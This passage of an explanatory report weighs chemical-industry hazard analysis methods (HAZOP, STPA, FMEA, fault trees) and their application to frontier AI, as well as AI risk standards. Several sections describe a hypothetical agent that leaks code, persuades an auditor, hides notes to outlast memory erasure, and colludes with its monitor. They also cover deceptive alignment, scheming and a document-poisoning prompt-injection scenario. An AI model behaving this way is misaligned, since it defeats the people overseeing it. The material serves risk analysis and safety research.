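At Anacortes and Richmond, the metal weakened while the process ran more or less as designed. Guide words focus a team on changes in flow, temperature and pressure, so they are poorly suited to finding this kind of damage. A team can add "loss of containment" as a deviation and ask what could weaken each pipe, as Process Improvement Institute recommends, but it needs a corrosion specialist to answer, and OSHA's rule does not require one on the team.

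### Did the companies already know?

Defenders of hazard analysis reply that accidents often happen because companies do not act on what their analyses recommend. Process Improvement Institute says that when a HAZOP meets all the institute's conditions for a good study, any accident that follows "can be found in the HAZOP report".

There is good evidence that companies leave recommendations undone. Delek's refinery had left some open for more than a decade. At Texas City, BP moved people into office trailers before completing the safety actions from a review of where to put the trailers. The clearest example is Richmond, where Chevron's specialists had made at least six recommendations over the previous ten years to inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with a better material.

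Richmond also shows a weakness in the reply. The recommendations came from corrosion experts, but their knowledge was never included in the hazard analysis. A company can therefore know about a hazard that its official list omits. The consultancy's claim is also hard to test, because its conditions include a fully competent leader, expert members and accurate drawings. Any accident the team missed can count as proof that one of these conditions was not met.

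If the reply is right, better methods will not help much unless companies also act on the results. In the United States, the legal requirement to do so is weak, as the Delek case showed.

### Language models as HAZOP assistants

A HAZOP takes weeks of experts' time, and much of its output is routine text, so engineers have tried to automate it for decades. Cameron and colleagues judged in 2017 that attempts at partial automation had not been fully satisfactory. Large language models have renewed interest in the idea.

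*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes an open-source platform on which an AI agent drafted a whole HAZOP of an ammonia plant, with 16 nodes, 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 actions. The agent rated 59 of 104 initial risks as high or very high. It also listed eight cases that might need a relief device where the drawings showed none, which a human team would want to know. But the developers mark every entry as a proposal and write, "No HAZOP team has met, and no rating is accepted." The counts show that the agent can fill in a worksheet, but nobody has yet checked which hazards are missing from it.

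Other trials are similarly early. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried several prompting techniques on a portable water production system to support the first stages of hazard identification. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompting, training on specialist material and stronger reasoning to make such studies reliable and practical.

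Larger tests exist outside the chemical industry. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from real hazard analyses in the car industry, tests whether models can describe hazardous events and rate their risk under the industry's safety standard. Its developers note that earlier work on language models in safety engineering consisted mainly of case studies. In aviation, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues had models invent accident scenarios and compared each one with the most similar real report from a set they had kept back (*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, 2026). Showing the models examples improved the share of valid scenarios by about 52 percent.

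The aviation test comes closest to what Suokas did, but it measures whether each invented scenario resembles something real. For safety, it matters more how many real accidents the model missed. A researcher could test this by giving a model a plant's drawings from before an accident and checking whether it identifies that accident, as long as the accident was not in its training data.

A model could be most useful as a second analyst. People in the same room tend to miss the same things, and a model trained on thousands of accident reports might miss different ones. But a team that starts from the model's polished draft may just correct it, as people with a checklist tend to stop at the end of the list. The team would avoid this by doing its own study before reading the model's, though that would save less time.

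### Have accidents fallen?

EPA counted 147 reportable accidents at 12,396 facilities under its RMP rule in 2014, and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023.

| Year | Facilities | Reportable accidents | Accidents per 1,000 facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12,396 | 147 | 11.9 |
| 2023 | 11,510 | 81 | 7.0 |

Between 2014 and 2023, the number of accidents fell by 66, or 45 percent, and the rate fell by 41 percent. If no facility had more than one accident in a year, about one facility in 84 had an accident in 2014 and one in 142 in 2023. Counts of this size vary by about ten through chance, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large.

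The decline is probably real, but several things stop it from showing that the rule works:

- **Reporting.** Companies report their own accidents, and only those that cause certain kinds of harm count. An accident that a company reports late, or never, makes the latest year look better.
- **Closures.** There were 886 fewer facilities in 2023. If the most dangerous plants closed, the average would improve without any plant becoming safer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the remaining plants had not improved at all, the 886 would have had to account for all 66 of the missing accidents, which is about six times the average rate.
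- **Timing.** The rule was already in force throughout the period, so a comparison of 2014 with 2023 does not compare plants before and after a rule.
- **No comparison group.** Better instruments, newer equipment, pressure from insurers and lessons from accidents such as Texas City could all have reduced accidents over the same years. Without similar plants that the rule did not cover, nobody can separate these effects from the rule's.

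There is even less evidence about the effect of the PSM standard. It does not require plants to register with OSHA or report their releases, so nobody can calculate even this crude rate. EPA's figures are a partial substitute, because the top tier of its rule has nearly the same accident prevention duties, but the figures also include plants in the two lower tiers. OSHA's 1992 prediction of an 80 percent cut in injuries and illnesses remains untested.

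Duguid's figures give a little indirect evidence about the PSM standard, though he was not studying the effect of any American law. The share of incidents with a missing or inadequate HAZOP was already falling before 1992 and did not fall noticeably faster in the 1990s. Inadequate written procedures, which the standard also addresses, featured in 34 percent of incidents in the 1990s and 44 percent from 2000 to 2005. These are shares, however, and a problem's share of incidents can rise while the number of incidents involving it falls. Duguid was also disappointed that incidents involving changes to a plant had not declined despite the interest in managing change.

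Studies with a proper comparison group appear to be scarce, partly because they are hard to design. Comparing plants that hold slightly more than the threshold quantity of a chemical with plants that hold slightly less is difficult because the plants below the threshold do not have to report accidents to EPA, and some firms reduce their stocks to avoid the rules. OSHA's staggered deadlines in the 1990s might have offered another comparison, but employers had to consider the extent of the hazards when they set the order, so the early and late groups differed from the start.

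The lack of evidence matters in the current dispute over EPA's rule because the 2026 proposal aims in part to remove burdens where no "specific data" show that the standards have reduced or would reduce accidental releases. EPA is right that such data are missing, but their absence does not show that the requirements are useless, and data showing that repeal is safe would be just as hard to find. The 2024 amendments have also not had time to produce much evidence. EPA estimates the savings to companies to within a few million dollars a year, but on safety it asks the public to comment on its assumption that cheaper alternatives will bring lower benefits.

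## Have these hazard analysis methods been applied to frontier AI?

Researchers have tried most of these methods on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), but nearly always on imagined or simplified examples. No developer appears to have published a full HAZOP, FMEA or fault tree of a model it has released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of established safety techniques on frontier AI "comparatively limited". The trials so far suggest that the methods are much better suited to the software, permissions and procedures around a model than to the model's own behaviour.

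In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett surveyed popular risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They made a case for one of them, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the PSM standard does not name.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised HAZOP for coming too late in a design, developed STPA as an alternative. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

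A controller is anything that gives instructions, such as a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. It bases its instructions on information about whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that information up to date. In the cooled reactor, the temperature controller closes the water valve because it relies on a reading stuck at 85°C. That instruction is dangerous even though the controller itself has not broken.

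An STPA has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the outcomes that nobody will accept, and the states of the system that could lead to them in the worst conditions.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time.
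4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe control action might happen.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied these steps to a hypothetical AI company that lets a language model agent run experiments on its confidential code. The agent can edit files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

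The company in the example has several safeguards. A weaker model that it trusts and a second copy of the agent both look for suspicious work, a human auditor checks what they flag, and a group of developers called the Blue Team can shut everything down. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrates on the danger that the agent will send secret code to outsiders. The Blue Team's power to shut down the deployment could be unsafe in four ways:

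| Problem with the instruction | What happens |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The agent sends out code and the team does not shut it down |
| Given wrongly | The team shuts down the agent when no code has leaked |
| Given too late | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send out code |
| Applied for too long | The agent stays off after the team has investigated and fixed the problem |

Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards. In his scenario, the Blue Team detects the attempt but hesitates because the agent is in the middle of important research, and believes closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, who underestimate how harmful a leak would be compared with a delay. The agent keeps running and the code leaks.

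The next step is to turn the scenario into a safety requirement. An obvious one would let security staff stop the agent without the research managers' consent. An FMEA of the monitoring software would probably not produce this requirement, because the software worked. A HAZOP of the shutdown procedure might, because IEC 61882 includes guide words for timing. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods could reach similar results.

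Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence is weak because he compares his results with a safety case sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive. A better test would be to give the same real deployment to several teams using different methods, as the ASSURANCE project did with the ammonia store. Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat inside a company, compare the results with those of its current process, and record the cost.

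Two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a Google service, rather than to AI safety. According to Mylius, they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the method is practical with limited staff time.

Mylius found no such method in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in 2025. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic procedure for identifying hazards.

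Language models may also do some of the analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to hazard analysis tools that use them. The resulting rules for such a tool include asking the engineer after each stage what to add or remove, stating that it may have missed hazards, and asking for clarification when a system description is unclear. These rules address the danger that a team will merely correct a polished draft, but an engineer can still click through a prompt without thinking.

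### Failure modes, guide words and fault trees

FMEA is easiest to apply to the development of an AI system. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025; cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026) adapts the version of FMEA used for production processes to building machine-learning models for safety-critical uses. The analyst can ask how each development step might fail, much as a car maker does with a welding line.

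*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" for complete systems. It lists each failure mode with its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. Many of the entries are failures any engineer would recognize, such as a tool that times out, a changed software interface, or unclear rules about who should deal with a problem. The entries for the model include hallucination (producing false statements) and brittleness.

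These model entries are less useful than the others because "hallucination" describes a symptom without locating a faulty part, unlike "valve sticks shut," which identifies a part that a technician can replace.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give an example that applies FMEA to the training that is supposed to give a model acceptable aims. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which the model only appears to have those aims, and the cause is training that rewards it for tricking human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. An engineer who gave a pressure fault the same detection rating would install a better gauge, but there is no reliable way to detect deceptive alignment. The entry therefore makes a good case for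 more research but offers little guidance on what to fix.

HAZOP has had less use. The closest published example appears to be a training exercise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Participants spend 90 minutes examining an AI system without automated help, using the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" to look for unrecorded weaknesses in the safety argument. "Deferred", for example, might prompt someone to ask what happens if a human reviews an action only after the agent has taken it.

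The purpose is to test whether people understand the system well enough to make decisions about it. In a related exercise, participants look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. Planted errors would also be a good way to test hazard analysis teams, because the organisers would have a complete list to check the team's findings against, which nobody has for a real plant.

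As early as 2017, Barrett and Baum used fault trees to map combinations of events that could lead to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence. They did not assign probabilities but hoped their model would be a foundation for doing so.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a more immediate example, in which the top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The branches are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight to detect the fakes, OR targeting of persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. The sketch has no brackets, so the minimal cut sets depend on how the events are grouped. If the fakes must combine with at least one of the other three events, the tree has three minimal cut sets of two events each. If the AND joins only the first two events, targeting alone is enough to destabilise the election.

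Brackets would fix the ambiguity, but the more serious problem is that the events in a cut set must be enough to cause the accident, and an election can easily survive undetected fakes. The outcome depends on how millions of voters react, which a fault tree represents poorly because its events either happen or don't.

### Probabilities for AI risk

Probabilistic risk assessment uses tools such as fault trees and event trees to estimate how often a system will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep this structure but replace precise failure rates with broad bands. Their framework works as follows:

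1. The assessors choose one aspect of the system from a list of capabilities, areas of knowledge, "affordances" (such as internet access) and parts of society that the system could affect.
2. They assume that this aspect is as strong as it plausibly could be, hold the others constant, and write scenarios that lead from it to some harm.
3. They rate each scenario's harm on a scale of six levels and its likelihood on a scale of nine.
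4. A workbook converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. It reports the highest level in each group, because an average could hide the worst scenario.

In one of their scenarios, an AI system can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the library. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

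The assessors estimate a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous capability exists, a 2 percent chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and a 10 percent chance that the misuse causes harm. The scenario's probability is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Test results can inform the estimates for these steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

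The bands are a reasonable response to missing data, but they may still be too narrow to cover the disagreement between experts. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates for some accidents were thousands of times apart, even though the teams could consult databases of equipment failures. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors who disagree to compare their reasoning and, if they still disagree, to use the highest estimate. This makes assessors less likely to underestimate a risk, but it pushes the results upwards. When they published, the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and no completed assessment of a named model appears to have followed.

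The most detailed numerical work concerns cyberattacks. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, Murray and colleagues start with historical data on how often a type of attack happens, how often it succeeds and how much damage it does. Experts then estimate how an AI model with a given test score would change each step. Repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges produces a range for the expected annual damage. A companion study found that AI raised the risk across attack types, sometimes by giving attackers new abilities and sometimes by letting them attack more often or with less skill.

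Some of the "experts" in this work were language models. They are cheap and available, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the models providing the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

Touzet and colleagues see a broader split between researchers who write scenarios without estimating their probability and those who measure what a model can do without tracing how that would lead to harm. A test score is one input to a risk estimate, much like the quantity of chlorine in a tank. Touzet and colleagues also caution that a safety case can't replace mapping the ways a system could fail, because its purpose is to gather enough evidence to argue that the system is safe.

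Jackson and colleagues' report draws on a workshop of 22 experts and lists what remains unsolved. Its authors include Wisakanto, Murray and Papadatos, who had built or promoted several of these methods, so much of the criticism comes from people who want the work to succeed. The main problems are these:

- **Form.** Researchers have not agreed whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others) or something else suits each type of AI risk. Results from different forms are hard to compare.
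- **Dependence.** Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.
- **Coverage.** Each study includes only some scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to show that a risk is below a limit.
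- **Checking.** Engineers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened.

The dependence problem is similar to the one caused by the reactor's shared sensor. If one capability helps an attacker at several steps, multiplying the steps' probabilities as though they were independent will make the attack look much less likely than it is.

### Where the methods fit

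Hazard analysis methods from the chemical industry work best when a system has a stated purpose, separable parts, measurable quantities, known failure rates and no adversary. The systems around an AI model meet most of these conditions.

In Mylius's example, one safeguard erases the agent's memory between tasks so that it cannot build up a plan. Because the purpose is clear, a deviation is easy to define. One of his scenarios is a bug that leaves some of the memory intact. The eraser is a distinct piece of software, so engineers could run it a thousand times and count the failures. He finds that nothing in the design checks whether the erasure worked. A HAZOP team would make a similar comment about a valve with no position indicator.

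Access controls and operating procedures are similar. A company can state which files an agent may open, measure how long a shutdown takes, and test its auditors with fake attacks. It can also define the unwanted event precisely, as a fault tree requires, since "the agent sends code outside the company" is as specific as "the vessel bursts".

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examines 385 faults from 40 widely used software projects for building AI agents and finds that failures rarely stay within a single component. An FMEA that considered each component alone would therefore miss many failures. But people wrote this software and can trace a fault from one part to the next, so they could still analyze it with a fault tree or STPA.

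### The learned behaviour of the model

The model itself meets these conditions poorly, starting with its purpose. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, but developers sell frontier models as general-purpose tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies must also consider foreseeable misuse, which most do not list systematically. *ARGOS* (2026) describes a related problem with robots that follow spoken or written requests. Existing automated hazard analysis tools start from a fixed list of functions, such as "lift" or "navigate", but an open-ended request can create a task outside that list.

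Some harms occur without a deviation. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of incompetence, in which a system fails to do what people want, from hazards of competence, in which it does something harmful well. A model that gives an attacker excellent help is a hazard of competence. Guide words such as "less" and "other than" direct attention to incompetence, so a team using them could easily overlook hazards of competence, which are more dangerous.

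It can also be unclear which harm to analyse. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal in training. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. The PSM standard largely avoids this question by defining a catastrophic release and listing the chemicals it covers.

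The model also lacks the kind of parts that an FMEA needs. Engineers assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that neural networks do not break down this way, despite the efforts of researchers who study their internal workings. Developers adjust billions of numbers during training until the model performs well, and no group of those numbers corresponds neatly to refusing dangerous requests.

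Measurement is also a problem. A model's closest equivalent to the reactor's temperature reading is its score on a standard test. Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that such scores indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely or harmful its use would be.

Few failure rates are available for frontier AI, and they go out of date quickly. A pump's failure record stays useful for years because the next pump is nearly identical, but a new model, or further training of an existing one, can change how often a failure occurs. Feakins and colleagues cite one promising measurement, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

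The last condition, the absence of an adversary, matters most for the arithmetic. A relief valve that fails 1 time in 1,000 does so by chance, but a person trying to get past a model's safeguards looks for the cases where they fail. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attackers probably do better because, as Touzet and colleagues note, they learn from their failures.

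The adversary could also be the model. Mylius describes an agent that persuades the human auditor to approve malicious work, and one that hides notes in ordinary files to remember its plans after the company erases its memory. The second copy of the agent, which is supposed to watch for such behaviour, might cooperate with it. Counting that copy as an independent layer of protection would repeat the mistake of letting the reactor's trip and controller share a sensor, but unlike a stuck sensor, the copy could choose when to fail.

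### Can qualitative methods do without the numbers?

Mylius anticipates the objection that STPA is subjective. He replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, because numerical methods can break down for unprecedented events. Feakins and colleagues say that safety engineers and AI researchers already accept qualitative arguments. They expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI, but think some ideas from safety engineering will transfer. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among strategies that do not depend on probabilities.

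Chemical regulation supports this reply, since neither OSHA's rule nor an ordinary HAZOP requires calculated probabilities. An AI company's lack of failure rates is therefore a poor reason to skip hazard analysis.

But the reply deals with only one of the five conditions. A team that can do without failure rates still needs to know what the system is for, what its parts are and who might attack it. It also needs experience to base its judgement on. A HAZOP team can say that a trip and a relief valve are probably enough because its members have seen such devices work and fail. Experts on frontier AI have much less experience of this kind, and their rough categories could hide disagreements as large as those in the ASSURANCE project.

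STPA avoids some of these difficulties because the analyst does not need to understand the model's learned behaviour. Mylius assumes that the agent might steal the code, without trying to predict whether it will, and asks whether the people and software around it would stop it. The approach therefore relies entirely on those safeguards.

That trade-off is worthwhile when the harm has to pass through something the company controls, such as a network connection or a request for approval. It is much less helpful when the model's answer is itself the harm, such as dangerous advice to a member of the public. The company can put a filter between the model and the user, but the filter has to recognise dangerous answers, and it is often another learned model.

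## Is there an accepted body of practice for assessing AI risk?

Leading AI developers agree on the outline of risk assessment but on little of the detail. They test new models for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds at which extra safeguards apply. They differ over what should happen at a threshold and what to compare a model with, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure a model's capability.

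RAGAGEP is an imperfect benchmark for AI risk assessment because it governs equipment and testing, not hazard analysis methods. It is still useful because much of AI risk assessment consists of testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, which is more like testing a relief valve than holding a HAZOP. The terms in "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" also set conditions that a practice can meet or fail to meet.

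### Recognized

Several bodies of the kind OSHA accepts as sources have published on risk assessment. Ziosi and colleagues describe what the main documents ask of a developer:

| Document | Publisher | What it asks a developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Manage AI systematically: settle the company's role, such as provider, producer or customer, and set objectives such as accountability and adequate expertise |
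| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Apply general risk management to AI: identify the people affected, look for sources of risk, and consider whether controls could fail |
| IEC 31010 (2019) | IEC | Choose from a catalogue of techniques, have independent reviewers check the analysis, and compare predictions with what happened |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | NIST, the US standards institute | State why the system exists, whom it affects and where people will use it, and keep revising the answers |
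| Generative AI Profile (2024) | NIST | Test the model, involve outside assessors under certain conditions, and monitor it after release |
| Technical guidance (2025) | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Set thresholds, choose a baseline for comparing risk, and share information |

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC also have a joint committee writing standards to support the EU AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring.

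In OSHA's terms, the ISO and IEC documents are consensus standards, and the Forum's guidance resembles the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets. IEC 31010 comes closest to the list of methods in OSHA's hazard analysis paragraph, since its catalogue of techniques includes HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees. But it is written for every industry, so a developer still has to work out which techniques suit a language model.

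The AI standards fit general-purpose models poorly because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they mostly address narrow systems, which do one job, and largely predate general-purpose ones. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to determine its role, but Google is both a producer and a provider, and a customer that further trains a model it bought becomes something like a producer. A developer that relied on these standards alone would be like the refineries that borrowed inspection practices from ammonia refrigeration, except that no better-fitting consensus standard exists for AI.

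### Generally accepted

Developers share the use of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, that trigger a response. They also focus on similar dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

The companies agree less about what to do next. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compare, Meta's thresholds led to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development". At Anthropic and OpenAI, each successive threshold brought in specific safety and security measures. Meta also assessed a model's benefits alongside its risks. Few companies left a margin for error, although a test may underestimate a model and a safeguard may fail.

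The choice of baseline matters even more. Many developers judge "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds to a baseline. They have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. Suppose every company allows itself to release a model 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After ten rounds, the permitted risk could reach about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without any company breaking its own rule.

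Aviation has a settled criterion for acceptable risk. The US aviation regulator sets one limit for everyone, that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI capability threshold is more like the 1,500 pounds of chlorine that bring a plant under the PSM standard. It determines when precautions begin, but not how much risk may remain after they are taken.

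A practice also can't be generally accepted if companies don't know what their competitors do. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, it said that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues found that researchers have no consensus on what "state of the art" risk modelling is, even though a European code already calls for it.

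### Good

OSHA has sometimes refused to treat published guidance as RAGAGEP because the guidance gave too little protection. To make the same judgment about AI guidance, an inspector would need to know which practices reduce harm, and there is little evidence on that. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI controls with controls in established industries, where practitioners know the controls' limits from long experience. Many AI controls are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record of use.

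Safeguards have held up poorly against deliberate attack. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. "Machine unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, suppresses that knowledge in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back.

When data are scarce, safety engineers can normally fall back on a ranking of safety measures like the one in EPA's rule on safer alternatives, which puts inherently safe design first. The nearest equivalent of inherently safe design for an AI model is filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Ziosi and colleagues report signs that filtering can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore cannot assume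 that the top-ranked measure will work best.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some encouraging evidence about tests by comparing how models behave in them and in real use. One worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. But OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where the rates were wrong. Similarly, the ASSURANCE teams' estimates for the ammonia store agreed better on the ranking of the accidents than on their frequency.

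Chemical engineering committees often tighten a code after an accident, which is one way accepted practice becomes good practice. AI has several public incident databases, but they do not share a definition of an incident, and reporting is mostly voluntary outside the EU. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response.

### Engineering practice

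An outside engineer can calculate whether a plant meets API's 3 percent limit on inlet pressure drop. Most of the AI documents are guidance and contain nothing as specific. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main exception in form, because it sets requirements that auditors can certify a company against, but those requirements concern management. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for assessing risk, that somebody is responsible for it and that the records exist. The standard gives the auditor no way to decide whether the company tested its model hard enough.

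A clause comparable to the 3 percent limit would have to specify the details of a test, because they change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰) and may then report that the model cannot do the task. With 200 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 2 percent. Ziosi and colleagues list other choices that matter as much, including the tools the model can use, the computing time it gets and the exact wording of the request. Developers often publish too little about these choices for anyone else to repeat the test.

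Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. Mature industries also often require risk modelling that follows international standards. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both estimates and guarantees, but they concede that firm guarantees are impossible while developers produce models by optimisation instead of designing them part by part. They recommend research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

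### Thirty-nine open problems

Ziosi and colleagues looked for what stands in the way of a consensus. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management in ISO 31000, the general international standard, and sorted the open questions into three types. In the first, researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus. In the second, AI practice does not match established risk management or challenges its assumptions. The third covers failures of implementation, where Ziosi and colleagues see agreement on what to do but companies or regulators have not done it well.

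| Stage | Misfit with established risk management | Poor implementation | Lack of consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identifying risks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysing risks | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reducing risks | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| **All** | **18** | **12** | **8** | **39** |

(One question about identifying risks, on how to foresee harms that appear only after other companies build on a model, has no label.)

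The problems of implementation are the closest thing in AI to a RAGAGEP violation, because someone could point to the agreed practice and show that a company fell short of it. For example, risk management standards call for independent review, but in many early AI audits the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided the scope and might have been able to block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding and lists of auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation. Another example is the decision to use a new model inside the company, which is often where the most advanced systems are used first. Outsiders know very little about who approves that use or on what grounds.

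Better compliance would not solve the 18 problems of misfit. For instance, companies using established risk management judge whether the remaining risk of harm is acceptable, while AI developers judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and nobody has worked out how to translate one judgment into the other. The 8 problems without a consensus include how much access outside assessors need and how to keep capability tests valid as models improve. Five of the 8 are in the analysis stage, where a company measures its risks.

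The small number in that column is probably too low. Ziosi and colleagues class the choice of baseline as an implementation problem, but they also report that developers use several baselines and have no shared one. A judge looking for a generally accepted practice would call that a lack of consensus. The counts are also weak evidence of which stage is most advanced, because Ziosi and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and warn that a short list may mean people understand a stage too poorly to say what is wrong with it.

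### A dispute over the basic measure

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. In later training, such as reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for doing tasks well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that the whole industry track how good models are after pretraining.

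His measure, perplexity, comes from showing a pretrained model text that it has not seen and recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

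He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example he gave was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to collaborate and called loss "an excellent research tool". He thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply by IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The right-hand column uses Anthropic's internal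 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

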